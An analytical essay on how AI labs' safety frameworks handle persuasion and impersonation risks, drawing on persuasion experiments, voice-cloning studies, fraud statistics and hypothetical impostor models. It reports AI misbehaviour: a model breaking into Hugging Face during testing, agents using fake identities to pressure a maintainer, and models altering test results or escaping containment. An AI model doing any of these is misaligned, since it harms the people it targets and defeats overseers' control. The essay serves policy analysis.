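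### The case for general ability

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. In the first experiment, chats with four models raised support by about 20 percentage points for giving illegal immigrants access to lower college fees, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of under a minute. An earlier study in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

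The experiment is good evidence that a chat with a recent model can be more persuasive than a campaign advert. It's weaker evidence about why, because newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their ability. Ability didn't predict persuasiveness very well within the study either. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high on a difficult general exam as an OpenAI model released three months earlier, but in the study Grok 4 ranked at or near the bottom for persuasion.

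Chen and colleagues also found that the best prompt depends on the model. Instructing GPT-4.1 to use information, which had worked well in the British study, cut its effect from 17 percentage points to 13. A developer that tests its model with a single prompt could easily underestimate how persuasive it is.

The two sets of results are compatible if persuasion requires a fair amount of knowledge and fluent writing, but beyond that depends mostly on training and instructions. This seems the most likely explanation, and it suggests that a general threshold would be a poor way to detect changes in persuasiveness. OpenAI could release a new version of the same model, with similar scores on research tasks, and find that it had become a third more persuasive.

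### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on how persuasive models have become comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were either AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, or humans competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

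The humans had several advantages. Some had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues that everyone would argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

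| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | About 13 |

No individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AIs were on average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

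The coaching took two four-hour sessions, in which the debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared and it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

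A model that can match coached debating champions at their own pace is already an excellent persuader. But its advantage over them seems to come from speed and broad knowledge rather than special insight into people. This partly supports the view that persuasion isn't a narrow skill, since producing 37 relevant claims takes broad knowledge. But it doesn't require the ability to work alone for days, which is what many general thresholds measure.

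These results give some support to Altman's prediction about the order of events. According to METR figures cited by Chen and colleagues, the leading model in November 2025 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person almost five hours. Microsoft's threshold for high autonomy involves tasks of several days. So at about the time these experiments began, models were beating expert persuaders in text but were still short of that threshold. However, these models were also among the most capable in general, and winning a text debate doesn't show that a model could sway a country.

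A model this persuasive would probably still have rated Medium on OpenAI's old scale, so the company could have released the model even if it had kept the persuasion category.

### Getting people to give money

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions instead of opinions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 compete against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

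Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the gap of about 15p is well established.

The setting favored the AI, since the canvassers had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start a message until the other person had replied. They might have done better going door to door. The result still matters for fraud, much of which happens by text message.

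### How long the effects last, and how far they reach

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. One month after part of the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

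A shift of 1.9 points after a single chat is still rather impressive, and makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it doesn't establish that AI can shift opinion across a whole country. The researchers paid people to have these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, and most voters wouldn't spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot that contacted them unprompted. In a real campaign, the other side would also be trying to persuade them, quite possibly with the same model.

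The experiments could also understate the danger. No participant talked to a companion bot every evening for a year, which is the sort of influence Barnes worried about, and repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect. The persuaders were strangers, so the results are little guide to how persuasive a chatbot would be to someone who already trusts it. Ethical limits also kept the stakes low, and a £1 donation can't show whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their life savings.

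Decay matters much less in fraud than in politics. A swindler needs his victim to stay persuaded only until the bank transfer goes through.

### Seeming human and sounding like a particular person

Researchers have done a fair amount of work on whether models can seem human, and some on whether they can imitate a particular person. A model can imitate a man well enough to fool strangers but not his wife, and very little of this work tests whether models can fool people who know the person being imitated.

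Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people exchange messages for five minutes with a human and a machine side by side, then say which was the human. They recruited 284 participants and analysed 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

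A page of instructions describing a persona doubled the rate at which the same model passed for human. GPT-4o, which didn't get the persona, scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A developer that tested its model without a persona could conclude that the model was very poor at passing for human.

The judges mostly made small talk. They did better when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few of them tried this. Since the judges didn't know the people they were talking to, the model could invent any life story, whereas an impostor has to get a real person's details right.

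Synthetic voices have reached a similar point. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of recordings each and found that the clones could sound as real as human voices. The clones didn't sound more real than human voices, though some researchers have found that AI-generated faces look more real than human ones. The test favored the clones, because the researchers removed breaths and other noises from both sets of recordings and regenerated clips with obvious faults.

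*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also tested whether a clone sounds like the person it copies. The researchers cloned 220 voices from just two recordings of each speaker, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both.

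| Pair of clips | Typical listener's share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

A separate group of 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were fake, recognised the clones as AI 61% of the time. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, which may help people detect a clone during a long phone call.

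These results are worrying for anyone who relies on recognising a voice, but the listeners didn't know the speakers and compared each clip with one they had heard seconds earlier. Barrington and colleagues didn't test people who knew the speaker well or who were under stress. A wife who has heard her husband speak for decades might do better than the volunteers, and would notice if he used the wrong pet name. She could also do worse than they did if she was frightened and half asleep when the phone rang.

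In text, a good imitation has to reproduce what a person thinks as well as how they write. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. It predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This result concerns opinions, though, and people would rarely use survey questions to identify an impostor.

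An older experiment came closer to testing familiarity. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked experts on Dennett to pick his real answer to a question from a set that also included four answers from the model. The experts were right about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so their knowledge helped, but the model still fooled them often. However, Dennett had published far more than most people ever write, while a thief imitating a landlord might have only a few emails to work from.

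None of these studies had a model pose as someone in a live conversation with that person's friends or colleagues.

### Real impostors

In January 2024 tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues note that a magician made the recording for $150. Almost everyone who picked up would have known Biden's voice, though from television rather than in person. It isn't clear how many believed the call.

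The best-known case of fooling a colleague also dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several other staff, all of whom were fake. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message, but the familiar faces and voices on the call were reassuring. The case shows that such a deception can work, but not how often, because companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

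In the summer of 2025, an unknown person used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. US officials said the attempt failed. Still, the impostor reached senior officials without needing long experience as a mimic, and deceiving just one of them could have been enough to cause harm.

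In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in its tests had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of this, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

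Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or about 71%, of losses to AI-assisted fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The scammers may use a faked celebrity to attract attention, but they usually have to persuade the victim to hand over money.

Scams in which the thief poses as somebody the victim knows accounted for far less, with the two types below making up about 4% of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, a thief typically poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. iTnews reports just over $30 million in AI-related losses from this crime, while the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts total losses from it at $3 billion. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice begs a relative for emergency money, cost victims a little over $5 million, according to SecureWorld.

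That share is probably too low. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be understated, and victims of a good imitation are the least likely to realise that a machine was involved. A tenant who is tricked into paying her rent to a thief sees an ordinary email, so she has no reason to mention AI when she reports the fraud. But business email compromise was very profitable long before language models, so some of the losses that involved AI would have happened without it.

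The recorded total is less than a tenth of $10 billion, Karnofsky's lower figure for a capability that warrants a threshold, and it comes from thousands of separate thefts. So far, this is consistent with his view that ordinary fraud stays below catastrophic levels. But these figures wouldn't include a single disastrous deception until it had succeeded.

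## Frameworks in force in December 2026, and whether impersonation falls between their thresholds

By December 2026 OpenAI had been rewriting its Preparedness Framework for nearly four months, but it seems not to have published the new version, so the April 2025 version remains in force. That version has three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and no threshold for persuasion or impersonation.

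### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. The company thought that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. It came to this view partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The other reason was that OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

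The most concrete change in the announcement was closer monitoring. OpenAI required its most capable training runs to use classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). This monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI was not running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

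A company that doesn't test for persuasion could make the same mistake about it. But neither event that prompted the rewrite involved influencing people, so there is no particular reason to expect the persuasion category to return. On 18 November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), including training without live internet access, monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and safety cases. It had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of these measures address models that escape or disobey, but a model that helps an impostor may be doing what its user asked.

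The version of OpenAI's framework in force no longer includes persuasion, though some press coverage suggests it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, lists "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas, along with cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. The list seems to mix two versions, since OpenAI introduced the self-improvement category in the same revision that removed persuasion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* mentions biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities when describing the framework's origins, but not persuasion.

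OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the latest safety report, published on 17 November, has chapters on the same three Tracked Categories and no others.

### What the Astra tests measured

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI released with the model in September 2026, includes several tests that sound relevant to persuasion or impersonation but measure something else. None of the nine sections before the Preparedness assessment has a heading about persuasion.

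One group of tests, on "deceptive interactions with users", has two parts, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". Both test whether the model is honest with the person it is working for. They don't measure how well it could help that person deceive somebody else.

Another test covers emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and Astra did better on this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This training helps protect minors against something like Barnes's companion bot. But the test doesn't measure how strong a bond the model could form with a lonely adult if instructed to.

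OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely when a user asks it to commit fraud and it has the tools to act. It is less clear how well this holds up against a user determined to get its help. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, with a fixed set of prompts covering biology, violence and cyberattacks. A good result on those prompts is only indirect evidence of how Astra would handle a request to impersonate someone's bank manager.

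Whether a company tracks a capability also affects how it responds when it doesn't know how strong that capability is. In August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, so it paused any work on the model that lacked stricter security. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, OpenAI likewise says it has treated models as crossing a threshold, out of caution, when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a good rule, but it applies only to capabilities that have a threshold. Persuasion has none, so uncertainty about a model's social skills never delays its release.

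### A general threshold crossed in November

OpenAI has now used its general threshold in practice for the first time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at High for AI self-improvement. Its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry.

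AI models, including GPT-5.4, had out-argued elite human debaters in text by May 2026 at the latest. About six months later, OpenAI released its first model at the High level for self-improvement. The original Astra was still below that level in September, when it solved 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, less than the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. By this measure, a strong social skill arrived before the general threshold, as Altman had predicted. But the gap was short, and out-arguing debaters in text takes much less ability than swaying a country.

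The original Astra also shows how uneven a model's abilities can be, since it was Critical in one category and not yet High in another. A company that tested only the model's skill at AI research would have missed the ability that worried OpenAI most.

Crossing the general threshold led to few safeguards against persuasion. Mowshowitz describes two of the dangers OpenAI had in mind for self-improvement. A model might corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for instance by altering test results, or it might run without authorisation after obtaining passwords or weights. OpenAI responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tighter containment during training. A customer who uses the model to impersonate a landlord in messages to tenants creates neither danger.

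### The frameworks side by side

Few other developers have done more than OpenAI, as METR's December 2025 comparison showed. Anthropic covers manipulation in the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for regulators, but its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had no manipulation threshold. Anthropic has since revised that voluntary policy, so the entries and verdicts on it below apply to the 2024 wording.

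| Document | Persuasion threshold | Impersonation threshold | General thresholds | Safeguards triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None | None | AI self-improvement | Security against theft at High; a halt to development at Critical until safeguards are adequate |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Manipulation named as a risk, without tiers | None | Loss of control, in three tiers | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
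| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | Harmful manipulation | None | AI research and misalignment | For manipulation, a safety case before release and level 2+ security |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024) | None | None | AI research | At least ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (2025) | Tiers for harmful manipulation | Not among the named risks | Sabotage and loss of control | Evaluation against the tiers |
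| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | None | None, but automated long-con scams count as a cyber risk | None; Meta added loss of control in a later framework | No release, or no further development, depending on the level of risk |

The impersonation column contains no thresholds, but a clause written for another danger might still cover impersonation. Whether it does depends on what the model can do and how much of the work a human has to do, so hypothetical cases are useful here.

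In each case, the model is assumed to be large and general enough for the frameworks to apply. A small, specialised voice cloner could fall outside Google's definition of a frontier model and below California's computing threshold, in which case none of the clauses would apply to it.

### A mimic with a human operator

The first hypothetical model can impersonate a specific person on a live call. With a few recordings and some old emails, it can usually convince a finance director's colleagues that they are talking to him. It can't plan a crime, so a human operator has to choose the company, collect the recordings, place the call and move the money.

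None of OpenAI's Tracked Categories applies. If the operator uses the call to get a password, the mimic has contributed one step to an attack, whereas a High rating for cybersecurity requires automating either the whole attack or the discovery of important software flaws. The mention of social engineering under long-range autonomy doesn't cover the mimic either, because a human directs it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also misses impersonation. It describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It places theft under loss of control, but only when the model commits it autonomously. If a person directs the model, the theft falls outside that category, even though the person may be less skilled than the model.

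Google's manipulation threshold comes closer to covering impersonation. The victim talks directly to the model, comes to believe something false about who is calling, and acts on that belief. Nothing in the definition excludes a model with a human accomplice. Google would still have to count company payments among its high-stakes contexts and judge the resulting harm severe. It would also have to notice the ability, but its published tests measure views about policies, funds and food supplements, and a model that is good at mimicry might get an ordinary score on all of them.

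Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model that can impersonate people but can't help build a weapon or do a researcher's job reaches no threshold. Anthropic's compliance framework might cover such a model if its tiers follow the definition in the EU code, which includes deceiving high-stakes decision-makers. A general who is given a false order is clearly a high-stakes decision-maker, but an accounts clerk who can send $25 million probably isn't, even though the clerk's mistake could cost more than most decisions by senior officials.

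The mimic falls between the thresholds at OpenAI and under Anthropic's 2024 policy, and Google's wording covers it only if Google chooses to read it that way. That leaves the three companies' usage rules, which all ban deceptive impersonation.

### A model that changes political beliefs

The second model is excellent at political persuasion and has no other unusual skill. If it talked to ten million voters and permanently changed the vote of one in fifty, it would change 200,000 votes, which could easily decide a close national election.

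There would have been a good case for rating this model High for persuasion under OpenAI's 2023 framework, which would have barred the company from releasing it at that rating. The model reaches no threshold in the version in force.

The Frontier Governance Framework explicitly covers election interference, so the model is nominally within its scope. But the category has no tiers, and OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. Monitoring works best when someone is running a campaign through accounts that investigators can connect and suspend. If the model leans slightly towards one party in millions of ordinary conversations, there are no suspicious accounts to find. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour forbid such a slant, but OpenAI can't enforce them until someone detects it.

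Google's threshold suits this case best. Public policy is one of the three subjects in its main study, and a vote is a change in behaviour as well as belief. Google also includes damage to democracy among the harms it considers. The main doubt is that an effect of one vote in fifty may be too small for the word "substantially", even though it is large enough to change a government. A threshold based on how much the model influences each person could therefore miss a danger that comes mostly from how many people it talks to.

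Anthropic's 2024 policy mentioned this kind of model only in a footnote. Anthropic's compliance framework should cover it more fully, since influence on a large population is central to the EU code's idea of manipulation. Such a model would probably have to pass an assessment at Google and at Anthropic before release. At OpenAI, it might have to pass one only if the unpublished part of the company's EU documentation is stricter than the summary.

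### A fraud agent that works alone

The third model runs entire impersonation frauds without human help once someone tells it to make money. It finds companies, learns how their suppliers write, sends altered invoices, imitates a supplier's voice when companies grow suspicious and call, and moves the proceeds through a series of accounts.

This is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to its Astra report about "dots", which it describes as always-on agents built to handle everything. Dots are ordinary assistants, and Astra handles requests for fraud more safely than its predecessor did, but they keep working while their owners are asleep, as a fraud agent would need to.

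The agent would come closest to a general threshold because its abilities are general. A model that can run a business for weeks without supervision can probably do other long tasks, so it might reach OpenAI's High level for self-improvement. That would require OpenAI to protect the weights from theft, but it wouldn't prevent release, as the release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

If the agent broke into mailboxes to study the invoices, OpenAI's cyber threshold could apply, which would require safeguards against misuse before release. An agent that used only public websites and stolen data bought elsewhere could do much the same damage without reaching that threshold. It seems odd for the rules to depend on how the agent got its information.

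OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest match because it includes autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. Its tiers are less helpful because they describe how well a model completes complex projects and evades its monitors. A very good fraud agent might have the top tier's ability to acquire resources "against active countermeasures", but that tier also requires a model to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects. An agent could rob companies successfully at a much lower level of capability.

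Under the same framework, OpenAI may also have to reassess the model's risks and update the report it owes to European regulators after a serious incident, but by then people would already have been harmed.

Under Google's framework, the agent could reach the manipulation threshold for the same reasons as the mimic. The framework no longer has the separate autonomy threshold it had in 2024. Its misalignment thresholds concern models that undermine human control, but this agent is obeying the human who started it.

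Anthropic's 2024 policy called for further testing once a model could do many software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which an agent this competent could probably do. The agent would have triggered stronger security only if it could also replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. The compliance framework covers both loss of control and manipulation, so the agent could fall within its scope on either ground.

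The fraud agent is therefore the most likely of the impostors to meet some threshold, but mostly because it works alone. Making its voice indistinguishable from the real person's would bring it no closer to any of OpenAI's thresholds.

### How many frauds make a catastrophe

The Arup fraud cost about $25 million. It would take 4,000 frauds of that size to reach $100 billion, the higher of the two figures Karnofsky used to judge whether a risk deserves a threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, which would take at least 8,000 such frauds. Reaching California's $1 billion limit would take only 40.

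AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, about 36 times Arup's loss. At that rate, losses would take 112 years to reach $100 billion.

A model could raise the rate, but the number of suitable targets is also a constraint. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and one in a hundred succeeds. Then 4,000 successes would take 400,000 hours of calls. A thousand copies of a fraud agent, working day and night, could make them in 17 days. Human operators using the mimic would need about 200 years of full-time work, which a gang of 200 could finish in a year. Both are feasible, but both would require 400,000 employees who could send $25 million because a familiar voice told them to, and there are probably far fewer than that.

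Smaller frauds have plenty of potential victims, and AI agents could attempt them much faster than human operators. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000, so it would take 2.5 million successful frauds to reach $100 billion. At the same 1% success rate and an hour per attempt, human operators would need 250 million hours, or 125,000 working years. A hundred thousand copies of an agent could do it in about three and a half months, if they had the computing power and nobody stopped them.

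Banks would notice a sudden rise in fraud long before it reached 2.5 million cases, and they would surely try to stop it. The agent would need accounts that could receive the money before banks froze it, and it couldn't talk its way past every transfer limit. These obstacles are the best reason to think that impersonation fraud will remain below Karnofsky's figure even if models become extremely good at it. They matter less if the attacks all happen within a few days, or if the impostor is trying to get someone to open a valve rather than send money.

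Whether the losses count together depends on the framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a total for severe harm and doesn't require it to come from one event, so 8,000 separate frauds could in principle count, but only if they came from a capability that the framework tracks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers theft by an autonomous model, sets the financial threshold at more than $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The Arup fraud was 2.5% of $1 billion. Forty frauds of that size might be a single incident if one agent committed them under one plan, but almost certainly wouldn't be if different gangs committed them using the same impersonation tool. Google refers to harm at severe scale without explaining how to add it up.

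Adding the frauds together makes more sense when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because that one decision gives all the gangs the same tool, even if the gangs are unconnected. Developers already think this way about biology, where they worry about how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help. But the total should include only the extra frauds that the model makes possible, since a developer shouldn't have to answer for thefts that would have happened anyway.

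### Whether thresholds should cover impersonation

Many people would reply that impersonation belongs to product rules and criminal law. Fraud is already illegal, consent rules can permit a doctor to restore a patient's voice while prohibiting a thief from cloning it, and losses so far are far from catastrophic. On this view, the table has no column for impersonation because the work is sensibly divided between the frameworks and the law.

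There is also a good argument for keeping the list of thresholds short. The ones that OpenAI's models crossed in 2026 led to demanding safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, tightened access inside the company and monitored every external use of the model with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A company will accept that burden for a danger it believes in. If it had to do the same for scams, deepfakes and every other misuse, it would probably set the thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, or stop taking them seriously. OpenAI's old High level for persuasion had this problem to some extent.

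The reply is convincing for ordinary fraud, since a threshold set at catastrophic losses wouldn't protect a tenant who loses a month's rent. It is less convincing when a single call could cause losses on that scale. Criminal law punishes the impostor afterwards, if he is caught, and gives a developer no guidance on whether to release the model the impostor will use. Product rules also lose most of their effect if the developer publishes the weights.

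Dual use is a weaker argument against restricting impersonation than against restricting persuasion. Restricting persuasive text would shut out most customers, but far fewer people have an honest reason to pass as a named person on a live call. Those who do, such as patients who have lost their voices, can usually show that the voice's owner agreed. OpenAI already handles some cyber skills in a similar way. Mowshowitz quotes its plan to limit GPT-6.2 Astra's reduced cybersecurity refusals to a small group that it approves separately. A similar restriction would be much easier to apply to live impersonation than to persuasive writing.

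A developer also has options between setting a full threshold and doing nothing. Before each release, it could measure how often a model fools people who know the person it is imitating, and publish the result. This would require a modest study with volunteers and wouldn't delay the release unless the company chose to delay it. A high score could then trigger a few specific measures, such as limiting live voice imitation to approved users and not publishing the weights, without requiring the encryption and constant monitoring that OpenAI adopted for Astra.

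Such a test could become unnecessary if companies learned to call back before sending large sums and power stations stopped accepting orders by telephone. Those changes would also protect people from human impersonators, and they would probably do more good than any framework. But thousands of institutions would have to make them in time, and a developer that has never measured how well its model impersonates people can't tell them how soon they need to act.
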